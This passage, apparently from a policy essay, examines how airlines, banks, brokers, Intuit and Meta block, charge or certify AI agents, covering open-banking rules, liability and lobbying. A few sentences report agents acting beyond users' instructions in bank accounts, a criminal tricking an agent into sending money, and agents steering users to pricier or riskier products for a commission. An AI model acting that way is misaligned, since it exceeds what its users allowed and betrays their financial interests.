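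United restricted outside software long before AI agents could buy anything. Wandr.me (2012) reported that United had become the fourth major American airline to stop travel services such as TripIt from reading customers' mileage balances. According to Skift, the airlines generally cited security and intellectual property. More recently, United began requiring people to log in to search for seats they can buy with miles. Thrifty Traveler thought the airline probably wanted to block specialised search tools, since no other big American airline had such a rule.

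A login also lets an airline see who is looking at a fare. PhocusWire reports that on 2 November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered airlines to explain how they set prices, as part of an inquiry into the use of personal data to set individual prices. Nobody has shown that United's ban is connected to this, but an agent that compared prices without logging in would make personalised pricing harder.

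United's ban does poorly on the four questions for spotting a protective rule. United wrote the ban and benefits from it, exempts its own app, and has published no safety standard that an agent could meet to qualify. As a private seller, United may choose how it sells. But it also encouraged other companies to consider similar measures, and if most airlines adopted them, travellers would face something close to an industry rule that no regulator had approved.

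### What closing the door can cost

American Airlines tried to reduce the role of travel sellers in 2023. It withdrew many of its fares from the older connections that agencies used and expected them to adopt newer ones or send customers to its website. The American Society of Travel Advisors (ASTA) protested, and many agencies and corporate customers booked other airlines instead. American reversed the policy in 2024 and estimated that the policy had reduced its revenue that year by about $1.5 billion.

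United is taking a much smaller risk because agents don't yet bring in much business. In the autumn of 2026, travel executives told investors that personal assistants such as Muse and Instinct had good prospects but had produced few bookings, according to PhocusWire. Phocuswright's *Travel Leaders in Europe Debate AI's Impact* cites an earlier Booking.com survey in which only about 6% of respondents trusted AI to make decisions. If agents become an ordinary way to book, the ban will cost United most on routes where another airline flies at similar times, because an agent can switch immediately, and least at airports where United has few competitors.

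In *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026), Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-checking company Trua, says that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable". He favors wider use of digital tokens that prove a customer's identity. His company would presumably profit from that, but such tokens could address much of United's complaint about shared passwords.

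### Which agents get in

Delta Air Lines has also kept outside agents off its platforms. Cross reports that Delta has no partnership that would let Muse or ChatGPT book there directly. Delta evidently trusts its own software to handle reservations safely, since customers who log in to their loyalty accounts can make and change bookings through the airline's assistant, Delta Concierge.

Southwest has opened up further by building a plug-in that lets people browse its flights in ChatGPT. The airline sued BoardFirst and for decades kept its fares off most booking sites, but in 2024 and 2025, when it needed more customers, it began listing flights on Google, Kayak and Expedia. An airline's openness to outside software seems to depend a good deal on how much it wants more customers. Southwest is still a long way from accepting orders from any agent, since the plug-in sends people to the airline's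 own website to check out, where it can sell them extras.

The companies that run reservation systems hope to become the approved channel for AI agents to book flights. The day after United's announcement, PhocusWire reported that Travelport and its partners had completed a live flight purchase by AI over existing airline connections, and that Travelport was promoting the method as leaving airlines in control. Eleven months earlier, United Airlines (2025) had announced a long-term deal with Travelport to deliver new features and extras to travel agencies faster. United's ban applies to "unauthorized" agents, so it could admit agents through Travelport without changing its policy. It would then decide which agents could see its fares and on what terms.

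The contract's wording also creates a problem for human travel agents. United's public statement concerns personal assistants, but the clause covers software acting for the passenger or for anyone else. If a storm cancels forty flights and a travel agency uses AI to rebook its clients, the agency might be breaking the rule, even though its staff have done the same job for decades and United pays to reach them. Associations such as ASTA have good reason to ask for an exemption, which would let their members use AI where travellers' own AI agents couldn't.

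### Why booking sites want it both ways

Booking sites quickly made deals with AI developers. Expedia and Kayak offered plug-ins for ChatGPT in 2023, and Booking.com and Expedia were among the first companies with apps inside it in October 2025. Travellers could search for a hotel by chatting in those apps, then finish the booking on the company's site. Cross mentions reports of further talks between OpenAI and both companies about their booking processes, but no named source has confirmed the details.

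The Travel Technology Association, which represents booking sites and reservation systems in Washington, has long campaigned for airlines to share complete fare and fee information with independent sellers. Its European counterpart has asked for similar access on fair terms. Both argue that travellers can't compare airlines properly if each airline controls who may display its prices, and the experience with Apollo and Sabre supports that argument.

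The same sites restrict access to their own pages. Expedia's terms have long barred customers from using robots or other automated tools on its service without written permission. Booking.com defended the purchase of Ryanair tickets through Ryanair's website, but it probably wouldn't welcome an agent that read its hotel reviews and then booked directly with the hotel.

This follows from how each firm earns its money, though it looks hypocritical. A booking site gains from open access to airlines because it is more useful when it can show every airline's fares. Its own list of hotels, with prices and reviews, took years and a lot of money to build. In the earlier example, Maria's agent could find her hotel on the site and then book directly with the hotel, and the site would pay for the search without earning its $90 commission. A deal that brings Maria back to the site to pay lets it reach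 ChatGPT's users and keep the commission.

Airlines have done much the same. In 2001 United, American, Delta and two others launched their own booking site, Orbitz, and promised it any fare they offered to the public. Independent sites complained that they couldn't get all those fares. United fought the 1984 display rules when it owned the Apollo reservation system. Forty years later, it objects to a new intermediary that could decide which flights travellers see. In both cases it wanted to control the point where customers choose a flight.

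A firm that demands openness from others may not accept it for itself, but its argument can still be good. A regulator could test such a demand by proposing a duty that binds both sides. Airlines would have to give fares and fees to any qualified agent or booking site, and booking sites would have to admit qualified agents on the same terms. Hotels and airlines could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a ban on taking payments for higher rankings.

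Booking sites would probably prefer a rule that let AI agents buy tickets only through accredited travel sellers. Such a rule would sound like consumer protection, and it would give travellers a known company to complain to when a booking went wrong. It would also make every agent's developer a customer of the existing travel sellers, and leave an airline-owned clearing house to decide who could become an accredited seller.

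## Banks, customer data and agents that move money

An agent that books Maria's trip could also manage the money she hasn't spent yet. Banks make a good part of their income by lending or investing deposits, and their cheapest deposits come from people who never get round to moving spare cash to where it would earn more. This inertia is also a form of friction, although banks don't charge customers a fee for it.

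### What idle money is worth

Suppose Maria keeps $10,000 in savings at a large bank. She is also paid $4,000 at the start of each month and spends it all evenly over the month, so her checking account holds $2,000 on average. The savings account pays 0.01%, as basic accounts at the biggest American banks have for years, and the checking account pays nothing. An online bank offers 4%, close to the best rates of 2025. Assume her own bank can also earn 4% on safe investments.

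| What happens to the $12,000 | Maria's interest per year | What her bank earns on it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | $1 | $479 |
| Maria moves her savings once | $400 | $80 |
| An agent sweeps both accounts daily | about $480 | almost nothing |

Moving the savings once would earn Maria $399 a year for perhaps half an hour's work, but millions of people don't do it. The daily sweep would add only another $80 a year, or $6.67 a month, and few people would log in every morning for that. An agent could leave a day's spending in checking, send the rest to the online bank and bring it back when bills came due.

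Maria's bank uses that $479 to pay for her app, card and branch. If it lost the money, it would probably start charging for the account, so she wouldn't keep the whole gain.

A bank with $1 trillion of household deposits, roughly the size of JPMorgan Chase's consumer business, would lose about $2 billion a year if agents moved 5% of that money elsewhere. Paying one percentage point more to keep the other $950 billion would cost a further $9.5 billion a year, so most of the threat comes from having to pay more interest to customers who stay. For comparison, JPMorgan's profit after tax in the third quarter of 2026 was $15.3 billion, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026).

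Brokers face the same risk because clients leave idle cash in their investment accounts. Shares in Charles Schwab and LPL Financial fell more than 6% in one session on fear of Meta's agent, Muse, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). A broker's own software can also leave cash idle. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over its automated investment adviser, which had put part of clients' money in cash that Schwab's bank then lent out at a profit.

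### From passwords to data links

The first budgeting apps asked customers for their bank password. The app then logged in as the customer and copied the balances off the page, a method called screen scraping. This works with almost any bank, but the app has to store a password that can usually also be used to send payments.

Permissioned data links avoid this. The customer picks a bank inside the app, logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a digital key that opens only those accounts, and the customer can cancel it. Aggregators, the best known of which is Plaid, maintain the connections so that each app doesn't have to deal with thousands of banks. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* says the uses include payments straight from a bank account and loans based on a person's cash flow, and lists a lack of common standards as one of the obstacles.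 Muse reads balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details through Plaid.

A data link that lets an agent read a balance can also supply the account details needed to start a payment. Another bank can use those details to pull money out of the account through the ordinary interbank network. Maria's agent might therefore ask the online bank to collect her $10,000 without opening the transfer page at her old bank.

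### The open banking rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gives Americans a right to electronic information about their own accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates household finance, took until October 2024 to write the detailed rule. According to Digital Transactions' *The CFPB Releases Its Data Privacy Rule for Open Banking*, banks would have to share balances, transactions, upcoming bills and payment details, free of charge, with any company the customer authorised. Institutions with $850 million in assets or less were exempt. Companies receiving the data could use it only for the service the customer had asked for, so they couldn't sell it or use it to target advertisements.

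Banking trade associations sued in Kentucky the day the rule came out (McGlinchey Stafford's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray*). They argued that the bureau had exceeded its powers, partly by banning fees. After the change of administration, the bureau agreed with them, and in May 2025 it asked the judge to strike down its own rule.

In July 2025 JPMorgan overreached by sending aggregators a price list that would reportedly have cost Plaid $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. Fintech and cryptocurrency firms complained to the White House, and within days the bureau withdrew its request to the judge and chose to rewrite the rule instead (Moran and Feighery (2025), in *CFPB Seeks Comments and Data on Revised Open Banking Rule*). Bank customers are no better organised than taxpayers, but here an industry with its own money wanted roughly what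 customers would want.

The rewrite has been slow:

- In October 2025 the Kentucky court barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule.
- In November the bureau, which expected to run out of money, planned a quick replacement that would let banks charge limited fees (Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025)).
- In January 2026 it received $145 million and went back to the full procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).
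- By early August it had sent a proposal for White House review, which ordinarily takes up to 90 days (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026)).

Four months later the bureau had apparently still not published the proposal. The most likely change, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026), is that banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. The American Fintech Council calls such thresholds "data rationing" and wants to keep the ban on fees. Experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expect either the banks or the fintechs to sue, depending on how the fees work.

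The delay has suited JPMorgan. By November 2025, the aggregators behind more than 95% of the data requests it receives had agreed to pay it, at undisclosed prices lower than it first asked for. The bank is already collecting fees that the 2024 rule would have forbidden, so a rewrite that allows fees would mostly confirm its existing agreements. New York legislators have introduced their own open banking bills, but these were still in committee in June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026)).

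The White House has given six agencies until 17 August to identify rules that may protect incumbents or slow down fintech firms (PYMNTS's *Federal Regulators Reach Deadline to Identify FinTech Barriers* (2026)). A new right for banks to charge their competitors for customers' data would seem to be such a rule.

### Is an AI agent the customer's representative?

The statute covers requests from consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*). Congress meant agents in the old legal sense, such as someone holding a power of attorney. No court or regulator seems to have decided whether an AI agent qualifies.

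The software itself almost certainly doesn't qualify for access under the 2024 rule, because third parties must be people or companies and must make binding promises about the data. The agent's developer could qualify. Meta would ask Maria for permission, promise to use her data only for what she requested, and collect it through Plaid. She would have to renew the permission every year.

The bureau's rewrite could take this away, because it has reopened the question of who counts as a customer's representative. The banks argued in their lawsuit that a representative must have a special duty to the customer, as a trustee does, and that a company doesn't qualify just because the customer has accepted its terms. If the bureau adopts that definition, it would exclude most budgeting apps and most agents. A developer might still qualify if it accepted a duty of loyalty like the one in Senator Warner's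 AI AGENT Act.

Even with a generous answer, section 1033 would only provide a right to information. It would let an agent find out that Maria is losing $479 a year, but it wouldn't require her bank to follow the agent's instruction to move the money.

### The blocks of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts because it was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing through open banking providers. So Muse can presumably still read a Chase balance through Plaid, but can't sign in and pay a bill. Citigroup and Bank of America have set similar limits.

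Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, described a similar policy two days later. Schwab lets AI models connect through routes it controls, and some clients already trade that way, but the models may not move money. Anthropic's product for financial advisers gets read-only access.

Banks fear agents partly because large banks say they have already detected them inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission and password (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). Mills reports that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and others phoned call centres. One executive said the bank struggled to tell an agent that a customer had sent from one that had broken in. The sources are unnamed, Morgan Stanley denied having seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services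 That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026)).

Wurster said that in a typical week Schwab sees a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times. That is tiny for a company with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster took it as a sign that clients aren't very interested. But the figure counts only the agents that Schwab recognises, and if the executive who spoke to Mills is right, banks may miss many. Either way, the block can't yet be saving Schwab much in fraud or lost deposits, so it looks more like a decision about who will control access if agents become popular.

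Robinhood, a broker that earns much of its revenue when customers trade, has instead let customers connect outside agents since May 2026. These agents can buy shares and make card purchases without asking for approval each time. Robinhood may be more relaxed about risk, but it also gains when an agent trades a lot, whereas a firm that depends on income from customers' idle cash gains from an agent that can view accounts but not move money.

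### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

The banks' strongest argument is about losses. Under federal law, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer usually loses no more than $50, and the bank has to cover the rest. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to whoever made it, at least until the customer tells the bank that this party is no longer authorised.

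If Maria gives her agent her password and it sends $5,000 to the wrong person, her bank can argue that she authorised the payment. It is much less clear whether she authorised a payment that a criminal tricked the agent into sending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays a social media summary of Dimon's warning that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers. Lawyers expect these questions to reach the courts (Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

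Maria may have no protection against a mistake she couldn't have foreseen, or her bank may have to refund losses caused by software it didn't choose and can't inspect. The same problem arises when thieves use data stolen from an aggregator to rob a bank's customers, and the CFPB has asked for comments on who should pay for such breaches (American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*).

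### Europe's answer, and Britain's

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018, predates AI agents. It makes banks open customers' payment accounts to two kinds of licensed company, one that reads the account and one that starts payments from it. The bank can't insist on a contract or a fee. Unlike section 1033, the directive therefore gives customers the right to act through a third party.

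The directive also sets out who bears losses. The bank must quickly refund an unauthorised payment, usually minus up to €50, and can then recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. Payment companies must carry insurance or a similar guarantee to cover this. These rules largely address the complaint that banks pay for other firms' mistakes.

The rules would still slow an agent down. European customers normally have to approve each payment with two proofs of identity, so they would have to approve a daily sweep on their phones every day. The German bank Scalable Capital, which opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, also requires customers to approve every trade, and it doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdrawals.

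Britain has gone further on the transaction in Maria's example. Since 2022 its competition regulator has required the largest banks to let licensed firms move money automatically between a customer's own accounts, at no charge and within limits the customer sets in advance. The regulator calls this practice sweeping.

A second European law, proposed by the European Commission in 2023, would extend data sharing to savings, investments, pensions and insurance. Unlike the payments directive, it would let the firms holding the data charge a reasonable fee for sharing it. Banks lobbied to exclude the largest technology companies, arguing that they would take customers' financial data and share little of their own in return. By September 2025 negotiators were reportedly close to agreeing to the exclusion, with support from Germany, which cited the need to protect consumers' digital sovereignty.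 The technology industry's trade group warned that the exclusion would leave banks in control of the data. Negotiations had not finished by the end of that year.

A company like Meta could combine people's spending with everything else it knows about them, which is a real worry. But the exclusion would depend on who the company is, however well it handles data, so it would keep out Muse and admit a startup's agent with weaker security. The American rule of 2024 deals with the worry more directly by limiting how every company that receives the data can use it.

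### How far the fraud argument goes

Preventing fraud is a good reason to stop agents from using passwords. A password can't be limited to read-only access, and a bank that sees only a correct login has little evidence for detecting fraud. JPMorgan permits another way to read account data, so its block does little harm to customers who only want advice.

The risk of fraud is a poor reason to charge aggregators fees, because a careless aggregator can pay them as easily as a careful one. The court barred enforcement of the 2024 rule before the first deadline for banks to comply, so any thefts so far happened under arrangements that banks and aggregators had made without it. In the opinion piece *Your bank data are being stolen*, Marchand (2026) nevertheless blames the rule for raising the risk of identity theft by forcing banks to share data.

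The better argument for fees is that answering data requests costs banks money. In a memo that became public in July 2025, JPMorgan counted 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in a single month, only 13% of them prompted by customers. Some charge for such heavy use seems fair, but JPMorgan's price list is harder to justify. If Plaid had made all of those requests, at the same rate all year, $300 million would have come to 1.3 cents per request. Plaid made only some of them, so the real price would have been higher. Answering an automated query probably costs a small fraction of 1.3 cents, though security staff and fraud checks cost money too.

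Charging per request would also affect agents more than older apps, because agents check accounts more often. At 1.3 cents per request, checking Maria's balance once a day would cost about $5 a year. Checking every hour would cost about $115, nearly a quarter of what the daily sweep earns her. A free allowance designed for budgeting apps could therefore leave an agent that checks often too expensive to run, even though the same allowance would apply to everyone.

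Limits on moving money are easier to defend than fees. A wrong balance is a nuisance, but money sent to a thief may be gone within minutes. Fast withdrawals can also endanger the bank. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. If millions of agents responded to the same rumour, a run could be even faster, and it would hurt borrowers and other depositors as well as shareholders.

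These dangers justify daily caps, delays on unusual transfers and fresh approval for new payees, but they don't obviously justify a ban on transfers to another account in Maria's name. The bank would need to check the destination, because a thief could open an account in her name, but British banks already allow such transfers. An American bank that allowed them up to a cap would lose some cheap deposits and very little security. A bank that refused even capped transfers would find it hard to argue that theft was its only concern.

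## When intermediaries adopt agents and AI developers lobby back

An intermediary that blocks its customers' agents can sell its own agent to the customers who still want one. It can then tell lawmakers that it welcomes AI, provided every agent meets the standard its own product already meets. Intuit is a useful case because it reports on its AI business to investors and on its lobbying to Congress.

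### Why Intuit wants some automation

In Intuit's *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), chief executive Sasan Goodarzi estimates that Americans' tax preparation is a $5 billion-a-year market for do-it-yourself software and a $37 billion market for expert help. By Intuit's estimates, TurboTax earns about $2.5 billion from do-it-yourself software, about half of that market, and $2.8 billion from expert help through TurboTax Live, less than 8% of that market.

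Automation threatens Intuit in the smaller market, where people prepare their own returns, and helps it in the larger one, where they hire someone. People who pay for TurboTax and do their own taxes could give the job to a general-purpose agent. But people who pay a local accountant $400 might switch to TurboTax Live if AI lets each of Intuit's experts handle more returns at a lower price. Goodarzi's slogan is that customers "buy confidence, not code", and Intuit would do best if AI could do most of the work on a return but customers still wanted a human involved.

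Intuit's 2026 tax season showed the same split. The company expected the number of TurboTax Live customers to grow by 38%, but it did badly among people who earn less than $50,000 and do their own returns. "We lost on price," Goodarzi said in May. TurboTax's total units fell 2% over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026).

There is little sign that AI agents took those customers. Goodarzi also blamed a weak season, in which about 2 million fewer people filed than forecasters had expected. The large consumer agents came out months after the April deadline. Intuit responded by competing on price, telling investors in August that it would accept less revenue per TurboTax customer to win more of them (Estrada, 2026, *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue*). Its shares fell roughly 9% in after-hours trading.

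AI is a more plausible cause of Intuit's decision in November to cut its forecast for Credit Karma (24/7 Wall St., *Intuit Q1 2027*, 2026). Credit Karma shows people their credit scores for free and earns money from lenders and insurers when it finds them customers. A personal agent can also match people with lenders and insurers. Librarian Capital's *Intuit* (2026) blames AI for the cut but advises investors not to panic, and Morningstar's *INTU* also describes the spread of AI in personal finance as a challenge to Intuit's consumer products. Neither report can show how many people asked a chatbot about loans instead of opening Credit Karma, so AI remains a reasonable guess at the cause.

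### A refund estimate inside Claude

Intuit also sells through the companies that might replace it. In November 2025 it signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI worth more than $100 million, which included putting its apps inside ChatGPT. Intuit (2026) announced a similar partnership with Anthropic in February 2026. Businesses can use Anthropic's tools to build agents on Intuit's platform, and people can reach TurboTax and Credit Karma from a chat with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

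Intuit says its TurboTax app in Claude estimates a customer's refund with the same core system that TurboTax uses, then offers to connect the customer to one of its experts. The waiter with two jobs could find out in a chat roughly what he is owed, and the next step would take him back to Intuit, with the estimate serving as an advertisement for its experts.

Intuit takes a risk with this arrangement. Anthropic or OpenAI could later recommend another tax product, or charge Intuit for its place in the chat, as Google charges firms to appear above its search results.

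Other intermediaries offer assistants within their own services. H&R Block introduced AI Tax Assist, built with Microsoft, in late 2023 and includes it with its paid do-it-yourself products. Amazon combined its Buy for Me agent with other tools in May 2026 to make Alexa for Shopping. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), says this assistant draws on a customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon doesn't tell customers how it weighs its own products against alternatives.

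### What Intuit asks for in Washington

Intuit's lobbying filings show more interest in promoting AI than in restricting it. Its *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 repeats the phrase "AI and innovation to benefit consumers and small businesses" under five subject headings. It also names three bills about AI and small businesses, the main customers for Intuit's accounting software. Legis1 reports that in the third quarter of 2025, Intuit backed a bill to create "AI Innovation Labs" where financial firms could test new products, and lobbied on data privacy and open banking.

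The 2026 filing also mentions an IRS report on data portability, meaning taxpayers' ability to move their records into other software. Intuit says Credit Karma can already complete up to 80% of a simple return before the customer opens TurboTax. It could complete more with records straight from the IRS. Intuit is now building something close to a private version of the pre-filled returns that the tax industry spent years stopping the government from sending.

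Two other items in the filing are harder to interpret. The first is the regulation of tax preparers. Stricter rules would burden the small preparers that TurboTax Live competes with, but they could also cover Intuit's own experts. The second is the Direct File Act, which the filing lists by number, although Legis1 wrote that the filing didn't mention Direct File.

### From banning agents to certifying them

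Intuit argues in its marketing that financial decisions "demand a higher standard of accuracy and reliability" than most other uses of technology. Sandeep Aujla, its chief financial officer, similarly told Estrada that Intuit adds an understanding of the customer's situation that a general model lacks. Customers can judge this sales pitch for themselves, but a legislature could turn it into a certification rule, allowing an agent to prepare tax returns only if it passed a test, or only if its developer kept qualified people on call. Intuit would have good reason to like such a rule, though its filings don't show it asking for one.

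Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a rule requires companies to keep tax experts on call, and that this takes at least $20 million a year in managers, training and phone lines, before paying anyone to answer questions. TurboTax already spends this, so the rule would cost it nothing extra. A newcomer with 200,000 customers would have to spend at least $100 per customer, when TurboTax collects an average of only $136 per return. The $20 million and the newcomer are invented, but any large fixed cost has the same effect.

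Certification is still better for users than a ban, because a newcomer that meets the standard can enter the market. AI health companies want a national licence for the same reason. Small newcomers have a better chance if the standard measures results. An accurate agent from a two-person company could pass a test on sample tax returns, but a rule that every developer must employ experts would exclude it.

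Adopting AI therefore seems to make a firm less opposed to automation without making it favour open competition. A company keeps the savings when software does the work. In May, Intuit said it would cut about 17% of its full-time staff to simplify the organisation, and it forecast higher profit margins.

A woman who earns her living preparing 300 tax returns each spring can buy the same AI, but so can every other preparer, and competition will probably force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. She would gain more from a rule requiring a long human review of each return. Large firms may therefore lobby for light supervision of AI while the people who prepare returns lobby for more. Intuit's interests are mixed, since it also sells software to independent accountants and needs them to stay in business.

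### The AI developers' own lobby

In October 2025 a group of companies formed the Agentic Futures Initiative to explain AI agents to lawmakers. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* that the lobbying firm Aquia Group organised it to fill what an Aquia partner called a "massive void". The initiative's members want agents to work across different companies' platforms while remaining secure and private. Albergotti points out that app stores and operating systems could otherwise lock users in and keep competitors out.

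*A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (Boulos, 2025) lists Intuit, the most prominent intermediary in the tax fight, among the founding members of the agents' lobby. The others are Anthropic, Imbue (the AI company where Boulos works) and four other technology firms. Intuit has an ordinary commercial reason to join, because Credit Karma and its accounting software need data from banks and other companies. It would face a harder choice if the other members asked it to let a customer's own agent file through TurboTax.

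Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit with 51, which put Intuit ahead of Amazon, with 48. In 2023 Intuit had 64 and ranked second, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*.

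These counts overstate the effort spent on AI because they include anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in even one filing, but they leave out people who used vaguer terms. Intuit's own filings name only about seven lobbyists, so most of the 51 presumably worked for outside firms.

The money is easier to compare. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives figures for the technology companies and for the political funds that AI companies and executives have financed. The ten-year figure for Intuit and H&R Block comes from Mark Pocan, a Democratic congressman, as reported by Legis1. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI work in the first three quarters of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*) and a record $37.2 million in the fourth (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for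 Lobbyists*, 2026).

| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit's federal lobbying | Year to March 2026 | $3.8 million |
| Lobbying by Intuit and H&R Block | Ten years | Over $85 million |
| Federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies | 2025 | Over $105 million |
| Lobbying firms' income from AI work | 2025 | About $129 million |
| Leading the Future, a political fund | Early 2026 | $125 million |
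| Political funds backed by Meta | Early 2026 | $65 million |
| Anthropic's donation to Public First Action | February 2026 | $20 million |

Some of these sums overlap, since the technology companies are among the lobbying firms' clients. But the 11 companies spent more in one year than Intuit and H&R Block did in ten.

Most of that money does not support access for agents. The large technology companies also lobby on competition law, children's safety and taxes. Amazon, one of the biggest spenders, blocks other companies' agents from its shop. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, slightly less than Intuit. The recording industry's trade association, which has different concerns about AI, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists that year, an amount comparable to the chipmaker Nvidia's, Bloomberg Government reports.

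AI developers also disagree with each other. Leading the Future got much of its money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and has spent some of it opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Anthropic (2026) gave its $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards, so some of this spending cancels out.

The industry's largest campaign in Washington could still help agents indirectly. Many AI companies want a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and the White House asked Congress for one in March 2026. Depending on its wording, the law might cancel Illinois's ban on AI therapy or stop New York from passing its chatbot bill. It would be less likely to affect older licensing laws, which restrict anyone without a licence and don't mention AI. Congress has not passed such a law, partly because some Republicans also dislike overriding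 the states.

Developers can shape access without lobbying, by writing technical standards. Block, a payments company, started the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2025 to look after shared protocols for agents (Block (2025)). The foundation's top tier has eight members, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. According to the foundation, each of its seven working groups, which cover subjects such as commerce, identity and regulation, has a chair from that tier. Meta isn't one of the eight and is developing its Personal Agent Protocol with other partners, so a small shop may have to support two standards it had no part in writing.

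In Olson's terms, people who want to use agents now have a few rich companies with a reason to pay for lobbying, which taxpayers lacked. Those companies want agents to have access, but they have less reason to insist that agents stay cheap or serve the user once they have it.

### Whose agent is it?

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* introduces a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at the institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. Hubbard calls AI agents "the next internet middlemen". Estate agents and lawyers have legal duties to their clients, and Hubbard thinks most people assume an AI agent works for them in the same way. But a traveller can't tell whether an agent found the cheapest ticket or a more expensive one that earns its developer a commission.

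An agent may also have more information about its user than any earlier middleman did. When Maria was looking for a hotel in Lisbon, a booking site could only estimate what she would pay. If she tells an agent she can afford $250 a night, a disloyal one could skip the $200 room and show her a $240 room instead, and she would think it had saved her $10.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure wouldn't solve this problem, because users never see the options the agent rejected. They would instead put a duty of loyalty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent, starting with high-stakes areas such as finance and health care. Hubbard recommends similar duties, along with audits, limits on surveillance, and rules to stop dominant firms from shutting out competitors. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) focuses more on ownership and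 argues for agents that users control themselves, which would require capable AI models that no dominant platform owns.

These arguments rest mostly on companies' incentives, but there is some evidence that agents do steer users. The campaign group Groundwork Collaborative says a study from the University of Washington and Princeton University found that AI agents suggested more expensive products, and risky ones such as payday loans, after advertising arrived in ChatGPT. Users who notice that an agent is wasting their money can leave it, but leaving gets harder once the agent has their passwords and a year of their habits and receipts.

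A duty of loyalty should also cover agents that the older intermediaries sell. If TurboTax's assistant owed that duty to the waiter, it might have to tell him that he could file for free elsewhere. An intermediary that supports the duty for OpenAI and Meta but not for its own assistant would be asking for a protective rule.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to other chatbots

Meta is the best-documented case of an AI developer shutting competitors out of its own platform. AI companies had offered chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through a paid product that lets businesses connect their systems to it. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants, which left only its own, Meta AI.

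Italy's competition authority acted first against the new terms. It argued that the chance to train AI models at this stage would not come again, and that Meta's exclusive access to so many users could do lasting damage to competition (Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the other assistants return for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee to have the same effect as the ban.

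On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) says this was only the second time the Commission had used its current power to act before finishing a competition case. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta.

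Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" because it would give OpenAI free use of a product that many European companies pay for. This is a fair objection to free access but a weak defence of the original ban. The Commission could have let Meta charge a fee limited to its costs, but it would first have had to work out what those costs were. Some smaller chatbot companies might have gone out of business before it finished.

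The Commission's case relies partly on Meta having built the connection for outsiders and already let AI companies use it. That makes the order a weaker precedent against Amazon or United, which never invited other companies' agents in. Unfortunately, the order could also convince platforms that it is safer never to give outside companies access.

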